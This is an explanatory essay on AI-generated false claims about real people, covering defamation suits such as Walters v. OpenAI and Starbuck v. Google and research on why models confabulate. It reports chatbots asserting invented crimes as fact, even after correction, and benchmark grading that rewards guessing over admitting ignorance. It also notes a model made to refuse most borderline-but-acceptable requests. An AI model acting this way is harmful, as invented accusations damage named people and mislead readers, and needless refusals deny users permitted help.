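# Invented claims about real people: how they spread and what honesty requires of AI models

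## What these claims are, and the cases on record

A large language model is a computer system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results all run on such models. Some of what they write about real people is false, and some of it is also damaging, such as a prison sentence, a fraud or a sexual assault that no court, newspaper or witness ever reported. Engineers and lawyers usually call these errors hallucinations. Since 2023, people in North America, Europe and Australia have complained or sued over them, and a few courts have ruled. The court files show in unusual detail what happens after such a statement reaches a reader. The clearest example is Walters v. OpenAI, in which a Georgia judge ruled in May 2025.

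### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits the website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF) had filed that day against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the board of SAF, a gun-rights organization. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then opened a new session and pasted in only a web link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl entered the link again. This time ChatGPT apologized and summarized a different suit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of SAF. On his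 next attempt, it named Mark Walters as the defendant.

Walters had never held either post, and nobody had sued him. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT supplied one. Monroe, who represented Walters, writes in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that ChatGPT then produced the complete text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, Gottlieb v. Walters.

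Riehl searched the web for accusations against Walters and found none. The case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF and the supposed plaintiff, who told him that the story was "completely made up, crazy, never happened". Riehl told ChatGPT this, but its next reply still described the document as a genuine complaint against Walters. He published nothing. The following day he and Walters each re-entered the same prompts, and the error did not recur.

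Walters sued in June 2023. Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on three grounds, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). She held that the output carried no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it to state actual facts. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors, the replies had stated that ChatGPT could not open the link, and Riehl admitted that he knew the claim was false. Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part, because Walters had offered no evidence of negligence, let alone of "actual malice" (knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is), which American law requires a public figure to prove. Finally, she found no damages, because Walters had conceded at his deposition that the episode did him no harm.

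So the court found that Riehl, the one person who read the claim, did not believe it. That fairly describes his view after about an hour and a half, by Loeb & Loeb's summary, but it is less certain that he disbelieved the claim throughout that time. In deposition testimony quoted by Monroe, Riehl called the statements "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He also took the story to his business partner, Brian Johnson, who agreed that it could be true and suggested that he ask Gottlieb. OpenAI's lawyers respond in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that the output described some other lawsuit, from files not on the public internet, and that no reasonable user would have read it that way.

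Both briefs are advocacy and quote selectively from the same transcript. Even so, Riehl had been friends with Walters for more than a decade, knew that Walters had never run SAF's finances, and had seen ChatGPT return fiction before. If he gave the accusation some credence until Gottlieb denied it, a reader without those advantages would presumably give it more, and most people who come across a false claim about a stranger have nobody to ask about it.

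### What counts as a confabulated claim

The embezzlement story is a confabulated claim, meaning a false statement of fact about a real, named person that a model produced without a source. In psychiatry, confabulation means relating a false memory with no intention to deceive. Models produce such statements because of how developers train and test them. Other falsehoods can look identical but have quite different origins.

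A planted falsehood is a lie that somebody published and the model repeats. In a mix-up of namesakes, the model attributes true facts about one person to another. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because the AI summary in its Bing search engine had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. A misread source is a real document that the model garbles, for instance by attaching an accusation to the wrong party. A requested smear is one that the user asked for, either openly or through prompts designed to elicit it.

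These distinctions affect what could prevent the harm, since removing a lie from the web does not stop a claim that was never on it. But a person who finds an accusation on a screen can seldom tell which kind it is. The early cases mostly involve chatbots with no web access, like the one Riehl used. In many later cases, the AI summary cites web pages that do not support it.

Confabulated claims also differ from kinds of talk that social scientists have studied for much longer. A rumor is an unverified claim that people share while trying to make sense of an uncertain or threatening situation. Gossip is evaluative talk about someone who is absent. A conspiracy theory attributes an event to a powerful group's secret plot. An invented accusation may become any of these once people repeat it, but it begins in a single chat window, before any person has told it to another.

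An invented claim about a person can affect both the reader's belief and their impression. Belief is how likely the reader thinks the claim is to be true, and it comes in degrees, as Riehl's testimony illustrates. Impression is how well or badly the reader thinks of the person. A claim can worsen the reader's impression even if they doubt it. For example, someone may judge an accusation of child abuse to be probably false and still prefer not to hire the man.

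A hedge is wording in a model's answer that marks a particular claim as uncertain, such as "allegedly" or "I am not sure". A disclaimer is a general warning from the company that the system can make mistakes. Riehl was shown plenty of disclaimers, including one that stayed directly below the text box and warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". According to Monroe, ChatGPT presented the accusation itself as fact, without a hedge. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the claims a well-calibrated model makes with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent are correct.

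A model can also refuse to answer, whether because of a rule against the subject or for any other reason. Abstention is a refusal made because the model lacks the knowledge. The model correctly abstained when Riehl first gave it only a link. There would have been no case if it had abstained again when Riehl pasted the link a second time.

### From the answer to the correction

A confabulated claim does its damage in four stages: a model produces it, a reader at least partly believes it, someone retells it, and a correction either arrives or doesn't. Each time a person or an AI system passes the claim on in its own words counts as one retelling. In the Walters case, all four stages happened within hours. Riehl half believed the story, took it to Johnson, and on Johnson's advice took it to Gottlieb, who happened to be the person best placed to know it was false. The claim stopped spreading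 there. In other cases the claim spread further, or nobody knows how far it spread.

In 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in the Australian state of Victoria, that ChatGPT was saying he had gone to prison for bribery. The bribery scandal, at a banknote-printing subsidiary of Australia's central bank, was real, but Hood had been the whistleblower, so the error was closer to misreading a source than to pure invention. His lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice of a defamation claim, but he later dropped it, so no court examined who had seen the answer or how they interpreted it. For a time afterwards, a filter stopped ChatGPT from writing his name.

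Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a man who had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy organization, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. The complaint relied on the European rule that personal data must be accurate, rather than on defamation law, so noyb did not need to show that anyone else had read the answer. The only known reader was Holmen, who knew it was false. He feared that others had seen something similar and believed it, and he had no way to find out.

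Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, was scrolling on X when he found an image of text from Meta's AI that someone had posted publicly. The text placed him at the US Capitol during the riot of January 6, 2021 and tied him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee that day. He sued in April 2025. Meta settled in August without ever formally responding and took him on as an adviser, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. No court ruled on his claims.

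Starbuck's suit against Google has gone further. The dispute began with Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, which allegedly linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing Starbuck (Claims Journal, 2026). He complained publicly in December 2023, but the suit rests on 22 later outputs, dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. The outputs included claims that he had raped a minor, had a criminal record, had committed a shooting and had abused an ex-wife who does not exist. He also alleges that the sources given for these claims were fabricated. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had prompted the tools into hallucinating and that his complaint "fails to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, Reuters, 2025).

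In July 2026 a Delaware judge denied that motion in full. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, took the allegations as true only for the motion, as the rules require, and asked whether success was possible, not whether it was probable. As evidence of the effect on readers, the complaint describes two unnamed people. One woman asked Starbuck whether the assault allegations were real, and another person "expressed belief" that he had joined the Capitol riot. The complaint also cites a figure generated by Google's AI, which said it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on it for this figure. Adams let the figure stand because, at this stage, she could not rule out that the system tracks such things and had reported them correctly. The figure is very weak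 evidence of reach, since chatbots do not ordinarily have access to records of other people's conversations, and a precise number with no support is what one would expect from a confabulation.

Adams also distinguished the Walters ruling. Delaware law requires proof only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, not that a recipient believed it, and Cason had ruled in Walters after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two unnamed people would eventually have to give their names and testify. If they do, they could be the first readers after Riehl to describe under oath how they interpreted an AI-generated accusation.

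### When readers acted on the claim

The best evidence that people have believed and acted on such a claim concerns Wolf River Electric, a company that installs solar panels in Minnesota. On or around September 2, 2024, its employees discovered that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, described the firm as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), served together with its complaint, discusses the four sources the overview cited. Two of them, an announcement by the attorney general and a local news story, concerned a suit against other solar companies and never mentioned Wolf River. The company does not claim this about the other two, a newspaper article about hidden fees and a customer review. The overview most likely combined criticism of Wolf River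 with the lawsuit against the other companies. Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to anyone who typed in the company's name.

The firm's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancellations late in 2024. When they pressed former customers for a reason, the customers said they had seen in Google searches that the firm had reached a settlement with the attorney general, The Star reports. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer raised the matter in March 2025, heard from the chief executive that it was false, and terminated a $150,000 contract anyway. The chief executive told the New York Times, in an article that The Star reprinted, that competitors were bringing up the supposed lawsuit in sales talks. He also said he had found Reddit posts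 citing the Google results, one of which called the firm a "possible devil corp". Google said that it had acted quickly to fix the problem. In November 2025, a search for complaints about the company still returned the supposed lawsuit by the attorney general.

These are all still allegations. Customers gave their reasons to the company they were leaving, and people who want to get out of a contract may give whatever excuse is handy. The complaint ties $388,000 to terminated contracts, while the company puts its lost sales for 2024 at $24.7 million, a figure that depends on an estimate of customers who never called. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, nevertheless describes the case as considerably stronger than its predecessors, because Wolf River is probably not a public figure and can apparently document real losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's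 state courts.

Similar reports about individuals are beginning to appear. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleges that a Google AI Overview identified him as a sex offender and that a concert was cancelled as a result. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) records the suit in an incident database whose summaries are AI-generated. If MacIsaac proves his allegations, this would be a clear case of someone acting against a named person because of an invented claim.

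The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning learned of his supposed trial for sexual misconduct when people contacted him to ask about it. According to The Star, a news site based in India had used a chatbot to produce an article and put Fanning's photograph beside it, and Microsoft's MSN portal then showed the article to readers in Ireland. Nobody has charged Fanning with anything. Publishers and their software did most of the retelling, and the claim reached a mass audience before any reader had a chance to doubt it.

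James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series "Black Bird", alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, which contained no such claim. He says he told Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint of October 2026 lists further false statements through late September of that year, including one that placed him in prison in Butner, North Carolina. A federal judge in Illinois had allowed part of the case to proceed that same month, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

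### Rulings outside the United States, and the weight of a disclaimer

In 2026 a Munich court found Google liable for an AI Overview. Searches pairing two publishing companies' names with the word "scam" had produced a summary that described a fraud scheme and gave advice to victims. The court found that the overview had confused the companies with other firms. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the court reasoned that the overview had combined material from several outside sources in a way that no single source did, and had presented an independent answer. Google therefore could not rely on the protection that search engines have when they only point to other people's pages. A search on February 10, after a formal legal warning, still returned much the same text. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, also reports that the publishers' letter brought no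 correction. In June, *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported that Google would appeal.

In a case that became public in January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a user's claim against the developer of a chatbot that had misinformed him or her about a university campus. No one's reputation was at stake. The court held that the developer is liable only if it was at fault, and it counted the displayed warnings among the reasonable precautions.

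Judges disagree about how much such warnings should count. Cason gave them great weight. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomes this on the ground that it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors, and pushes journalists to verify what they get. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, is critical of Walters's suit but notes that if general disclaimers are enough to negate liability, "this litigation genre is moot". Monroe had argued that a disclaimer covering everything gives readers no information about the particular claim they are reading, and likened OpenAI to the neighborhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not". Adams declined to rely on Google's disclaimers until she knew how they were worded, how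 prominent they were and whether the people reading about Starbuck had seen them.

Monroe distinguishes a disclaimer from a hedge, and the distinction seems right as far as it goes. A warning that appears above true and false answers alike doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Experiments can measure whether it makes readers more careful in general, but neither American judge had such a measurement. Cason had the testimony of one experienced user who had the real complaint.

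### Why lawsuits are a poor sample

The Star counted at least six American defamation suits over AI-generated content in the two years to November 2025, and none appeared to have reached a jury. In *Defamation in the AI Age*, a law firm's overview, Lambert identifies only one case that "has provided some answers", Walters. It is an odd case to learn from because only one person read the claim, that person was the plaintiff's friend, and nobody suffered a loss.

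Settlement is part of the reason. Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, told the New York Times in the same article that she expects companies to settle whenever they look vulnerable, because a verdict against them could invite many more claims. Strong cases then end in private, as Starbuck's suit against Meta did, and published rulings come disproportionately from weak ones. The plaintiffs are also unusual. They include a radio host, an influencer, a well-known musician and a company with its own general counsel, all with the money, audience or motive to pursue a lawsuit. Some of them also searched for false claims about themselves. Adams left open whether Starbuck himself received some of the outputs he is suing over, which matters because an accusation that only its target has read has not yet damaged his reputation.

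The opposite error is probably larger, although nobody has measured it. Chat answers are private and vary from one session to the next, so the person they describe usually has no way to learn of them. Wolf River found out only because its salespeople could ask departing customers why they were leaving. A landlord or employer might look up an applicant, read about a conviction that never happened and pick someone else. They would have no reason to explain their choice, and the applicant would have no evidence to take to court.

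## How a language model comes to invent a fact about a person

When Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link that it could not open, it described a lawsuit anyway. The two stages in which developers build language models explain much of this behavior. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text as accurately as possible, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and sometimes declines. Pretraining creates the tendency to fill gaps, and post-training often fails to remove it.

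### Facts that appear only once

A language model rarely gets spelling, grammar or the layout of a court complaint wrong, because these follow patterns that recur millions of times. But a person's birthday can't be inferred from such patterns, so a model can only learn it from a text that mentions it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call these arbitrary facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a different title for his dissertation, and none had the right title or year.

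Kalai and colleagues start with an easier task than writing. Suppose a model has to sort statements about people's birthdays into true and false, and half of them are true. For people who don't appear in its training data, it can do no better than chance. Writing a true statement is harder than recognizing one, because each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. A model that sorts no better than chance is wrong half the time, so nearly everything it writes about those birthdays will be false.

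The proof also needs an estimate of how many facts are missing, which comes from a method devised by Alan Turing. Imagine that the training text mentions birthdays 100 times. Eighty of the mentions concern celebrities who come up again and again, and the other 20 concern 20 people who come up once each. If a fifth of the mentions so far were one-offs, roughly a fifth of the next hundred will probably concern people who have not come up at all. Kalai and colleagues call that fifth the singleton rate. For arbitrary facts, they show that with at least 99 percent probability:

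error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 wrong answers, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the model must get at least 19 percent of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 percent, so the formula is useful mainly for very large collections of text.

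The last term explains why a base model doesn't just answer "I don't know." A model that always gave that answer would make no false statements, but it would match its training text badly, so δ would be large, and pretraining pushes δ toward zero. In ordinary text about people, writers give a birth date far more often than they admit not knowing it, and a model that imitates the text will do the same.

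*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, presented an earlier version of the argument that did not cover questions or admissions of ignorance. It assumed that all unseen statements look about equally likely to be true to anyone who has seen only the training text. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result and describes a looser version, in which some unseen statements may be more likely than others, up to a limited factor. Facts about people only partly fit the strict assumption. A name can be a clue to someone's nationality or age, so some guesses will beat chance, but it gives no information about whether they have been sued.

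Accusations also differ from birthdays in that everyone has a birthday, whereas most people have no criminal record. A model asked whether a stranger has been convicted could therefore almost always be right by answering no. The theorem applies more naturally when a question assumes there was a case and asks for its details, because there are thousands of possible charges, courts and dates, and nothing in the training text shows which are correct.

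The theorem also does not make invention inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be a poor base model, but developers can depart from the base model in post-training.

### Why a guess pays

Developers teach models to decline, but they judge their progress largely by benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones. Nine gave a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

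Guessing can only help a model's score under this grading. A model with a one-in-twenty chance of being right earns an average of 0.05 points by answering and zero by abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure, and it will look like the better product on a leaderboard. If wrong answers lost points, guessing could lower a model's score. Kalai and colleagues compare current models to students who bluff on an exam, except that students later learn from embarrassment that bluffing has consequences.

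This is an argument from incentives, supported by arithmetic and a small survey. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, did not test it by training otherwise identical models under different grading. The results of some 2026 models are at least consistent with the argument. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, reports accuracy separately from a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57 percent, but a hallucination rate of 86 percent, according to The Decoder. It therefore answered about 37 percent of all the questions wrongly and declined to answer only about 6 percent. The hallucination rate was 50 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

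Knowing more facts therefore doesn't make a model more willing to admit what it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 later ranked first on the benchmark's accuracy measure and fifteenth on avoiding hallucination. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos 5.1 model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without outside sources. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. None of these tests is specific to people, but they show that models of similar ability differ considerably in how readily they decline to answer, and that a new version can be less ready to decline than the previous one.

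### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Several models have internal signals that register when a name is unknown, which should make it easier for them to abstain at the right moment. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool separates a model's internal activity into thousands of signals, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

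Some signals came on almost only for known items, and others almost only for unknown ones. The clearest signal for unknown names responded to "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It had formed during pretraining, before anyone taught the model to decline, so post-training seems to have reused an existing signal.

To test whether the signals affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues altered them directly and asked the smallest Gemma model 100 questions about unknown items. The model declined almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name signal, and much less often when they removed it. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1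 8B. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown item, the smallest Gemma model still favored answering yes.

Experiments in 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, showed how this safeguard can fail. In Haiku, signals associated with being unable to answer come on by default when a user asks a question, and recognizing a name or topic weakens them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him, but when asked about Michael Jordan, it recognized the name and answered basketball. When the experimenters artificially turned on the recognition signals for Batkin, Haiku named sports apparently at random, including chess.

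A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it credited him with a famous paper on image recognition that other people had written. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the recognition signals, which was enough to suppress the model's default of declining. When the experimenters suppressed those signals strongly enough, Haiku declined for Karpathy too. A name the model partly recognizes may therefore be riskier than one it has never encountered.

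The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. The experimenters had to push the signals much harder than they move in normal use, and switching on the unknown-name signals was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. The mechanism fits some of the people in the court cases, such as a radio host and a small-town mayor, whose names appear in a fair number of texts that leave most questions about them unanswered. It fits Arve Hjalmar Holmen less well, because he had no public profile and a model with a working default should have declined to describe him.

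### How the question supplies the missing story

The wording of a question can also lead a model to answer when it would otherwise decline. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on 62,411 things that do not exist, including invented medical terms, conferences, elections and accidents. Jung and Gonen created the names by recombining parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than three billion documents. They counted any answer that supplied information about one of these items as a hallucination. Another AI model scored the answers, after they had checked its scoring against that of four human annotators on 120 answers.

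On the full set, six widely used open models gave such answers 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4 percent of the time when asked what it meant. Asking what something means presupposes that it exists. Smaller subsets allowed comparisons among more models. The figures below, rounded to whole percentages, are for the invented entities, such as events and creative works, which are closer to people than technical terms are.

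| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 38 | 26 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 19 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 31 | 14 | 28 |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, shows the effect most clearly. It almost always said that an invented event did not exist when asked directly, but gave a location four times out of five when asked where the event happened. The newer Gemini Flash did worse than its predecessor, and in the Llama 3 family the 70-billion-parameter model hallucinated more than the much smaller one on most questions. Llama 3.1 8B has the best figures in the table partly because it often declines to answer, even about things that do exist.

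Jung and Gonen left out the names of people, so their results apply to people only indirectly. Their method would be hard to use on names, since almost any plausible combination of a first name and a surname belongs to somebody. They did find that models treated nonexistent things much as they treated real but rare ones, meaning those with no more than 15 mentions in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates for nonexistent and rare things correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.31 for nonexistent and common things. This finding is relevant to private people because they, too, are rare in a model's training text.

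The question "What is Mark Walters accused of?" assumes that he has been accused, just as "Where did it happen?" assumes that something happened. Riehl's request for a summary of a complaint assumed more, because such a summary has to contain a plaintiff, a defendant and some wrongdoing. Once ChatGPT had named Walters, each further request assumed that the previous answer was true.

Even a neutral request for a biography calls for many facts. A model may have learned a person's profession and home town but not the schools, marriages and dates that biographies normally include, and it may guess each missing detail. The correct details make the guesses more convincing, as in the answer about Holmen.

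Shared names cause a different problem. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) gave models names that can refer to more than one type of thing and checked whether they chose the meaning the question called for. The models chose correctly 85 percent of the time on average, but as little as 75 percent of the time when the question gave few clues. Telling two people apart is probably harder than telling a company from a fruit, because the surrounding words are more alike. Jeffery Battle and the convicted terrorist with nearly the same name, for example, were both men whose life story someone might ask for.

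Web search replaces some of this guesswork with documents, but the documents may concern someone else. A model that answers from search results bases its text on both the question and the retrieved pages. That is probably how a model came to attribute other solar firms' lawsuit to Wolf River Electric. Jung and Gonen observed that search often helps chatbots recognize a nonexistent thing, probably because the search returns nothing. They also warned that a rare term may return a few matches and still lead to an invented answer. A search for a person's name will nearly always return something, and an employer looking up an applicant has no guarantee that the results concern the right person.

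### Why the guess can be an accusation

A model may fill a gap with a crime rather than a hobby partly because its guesses follow associations. Haiku wrongly credited Karpathy with a paper, but the guess was sensible because the paper came from his field. The same process works badly for someone whose name appears mainly in reports about a crime. Brian Hood exposed a bribery scandal, so texts about it mention him alongside bribery, charges and prison sentences, but may cover who reported whom in a single sentence. A model that retains the association and loses that detail is likely to describe him as a culprit. This explanation of Hood's case is inferred from the known facts, since nobody has published an analysis of ChatGPT's internal activity when it described him.

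Victims, witnesses, lawyers and crime reporters are exposed in the same way. People who have appeared in print only once or twice presumably are too. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an obituary, which may be the only text that mentions someone's birthday. A local court report could also be the only text that mentions a private person at all.

The form of a document can also lead a model to invent an offense. Legal complaints, police bulletins and news stories that begin with an arrest all name an offense, so a model that has started to write one will fill in an offense. PhantomBench includes a harmless equivalent. Asked for the location of a nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 identified it as the "North Tarrytown train disaster" in New York. Mistral 7B wrote that the crash was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles International Airport on a specific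 day in 2017.

Mistral's answer also shows that a model can deny one false story and add another. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstentions and found that 23 went on to make specific factual claims about something related. Eleven of those 23 contained a falsehood. If the same happened in answers about people, a model might correctly say that it knew of no fraud case against someone and then mention a bankruptcy that never took place. Jung and Gonen did not test that, and neither they nor Ferrando and colleagues counted how often inventions are damaging.

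### Error rates on questions about people

OpenAI used to publish results from PersonQA, a test of how often a model answered falsely when asked for publicly available facts about public figures. In April 2025 it reported rates of 33 percent for its o3 model and 48 percent for the smaller o4-mini, against 16 percent for the older o1. The newer models reasoned better and made more claims overall, so they made more correct claims as well as more false ones. These models are now long out of date, and the test covered only people about whom public information existed.

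OpenAI tested how often its models make false claims in biographies, with and without web search. It used FActScore, a test in which a model writes about people who have Wikipedia pages and a checker examines each claim. Without search, 3.7 percent of claims were false for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 24.2 percent for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025. With search, the shares were 1.0 and 5.7 percent, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Search therefore cut the share of false claims by roughly three quarters in both models.

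Small error rates add up over a whole biography. If a text contains 20 claims and each has an independent 3.7 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 53 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is 18 percent. In practice, errors probably cluster on particular people and topics, which would leave more biographies free of error but put more errors in the rest. Most errors are probably wrong dates and job titles. Models also find it easier to be accurate about people with Wikipedia pages than about people without them.

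More recent reports from developers contain less about people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports factual errors on three sets of prompts. One set came from ChatGPT conversations heavy in factual questions, another came from conversations in which users had flagged an error, and the third covered medicine, law and finance. A grading model with web access measured the share of claims that were false and the share of answers with at least one false claim. On all three sets, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that it chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. It gives no separate result for questions about named individuals.

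The most direct test of invented accusations comes from a much smaller project, Apertus, a family of open models developed mainly by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing center. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the safety team tried, before release, to get the models to defame private people. The team used a two-stage prompt to elicit details of a nonexistent lawsuit. They also looked for biographies accurate enough to identify a real private person but wrong about that person's life. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian written in Cyrillic, and chose Serbian because it has relatively little training text.

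The models refused most requests for a biography, although the results varied considerably with the language and the name. When they did write one, they added disclaimers or wrote something that could not reasonably be linked to a real person. They rejected the supposed lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian. The report gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how often the models accepted the lawsuit in Serbian or how many names the team tried.

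Two features of Apertus may have helped. The developers removed personal information from the training text of the first version, on which this one builds, so the models have fewer partly learned facts about private people. The models also became much more likely to refuse requests in general. During post-training, the smaller model's refusal rate on a test of prompts that sound harmful but are mostly acceptable rose from 3.6 to 81.5 percent. Some of the caution about private people may come from this general tendency to refuse, which would also block legitimate questions.

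The Serbian result is harder to dismiss because the same weakness appeared in a separate test, where the models consistently warned users about harmful health advice, again except in Serbian. In both tests the prompt contained a false assumption that the model should have challenged, and the habit of challenging such assumptions seems not to have carried over fully from languages in which the model had more training. But models described Hood, Walters and Starbuck falsely in English, the language in which developers do most of their testing.

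## Why a reader believes a claim that comes from an AI

People who read an invented accusation in a chat window know that a computer wrote it, but this may not make them doubt it much. In experiments with labels, people believe a text only slightly less when they learn that an AI produced it. When people can consult a chatbot themselves, they usually adopt its answer, even when it is wrong. Almost none of these experiments involved accusations against real people; they used headlines, policy arguments, health advice and puzzles.

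### Labels on other people's text

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 participants in total. In the first, about 2,000 Americans saw 16 news stories in the format of Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. Each story had two possible headlines, the human-written original and one that ChatGPT had written from the full article. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on ChatGPT's headlines, and one of these groups also saw it on some human headlines. A final group saw the false stories marked as false. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them.

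The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for the "false" label. The AI label lowered ratings of true headlines about as much as false ones, so it did not help readers tell them apart. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. Labeling ChatGPT's headlines lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, about as much as ChatGPT's wording had raised it.

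In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label had no detectable effect when participants learned that a journalist had chosen the topic and AI had only polished or drafted the text. It lowered ratings when they learned that AI had done everything, and by about the same amount when they received no explanation. People apparently assume that no human was involved. That assumption is correct for a chatbot's answer, so the full reduction should apply there. Across the two experiments, however, the full reduction in perceived accuracy was only about two to four percentage points.

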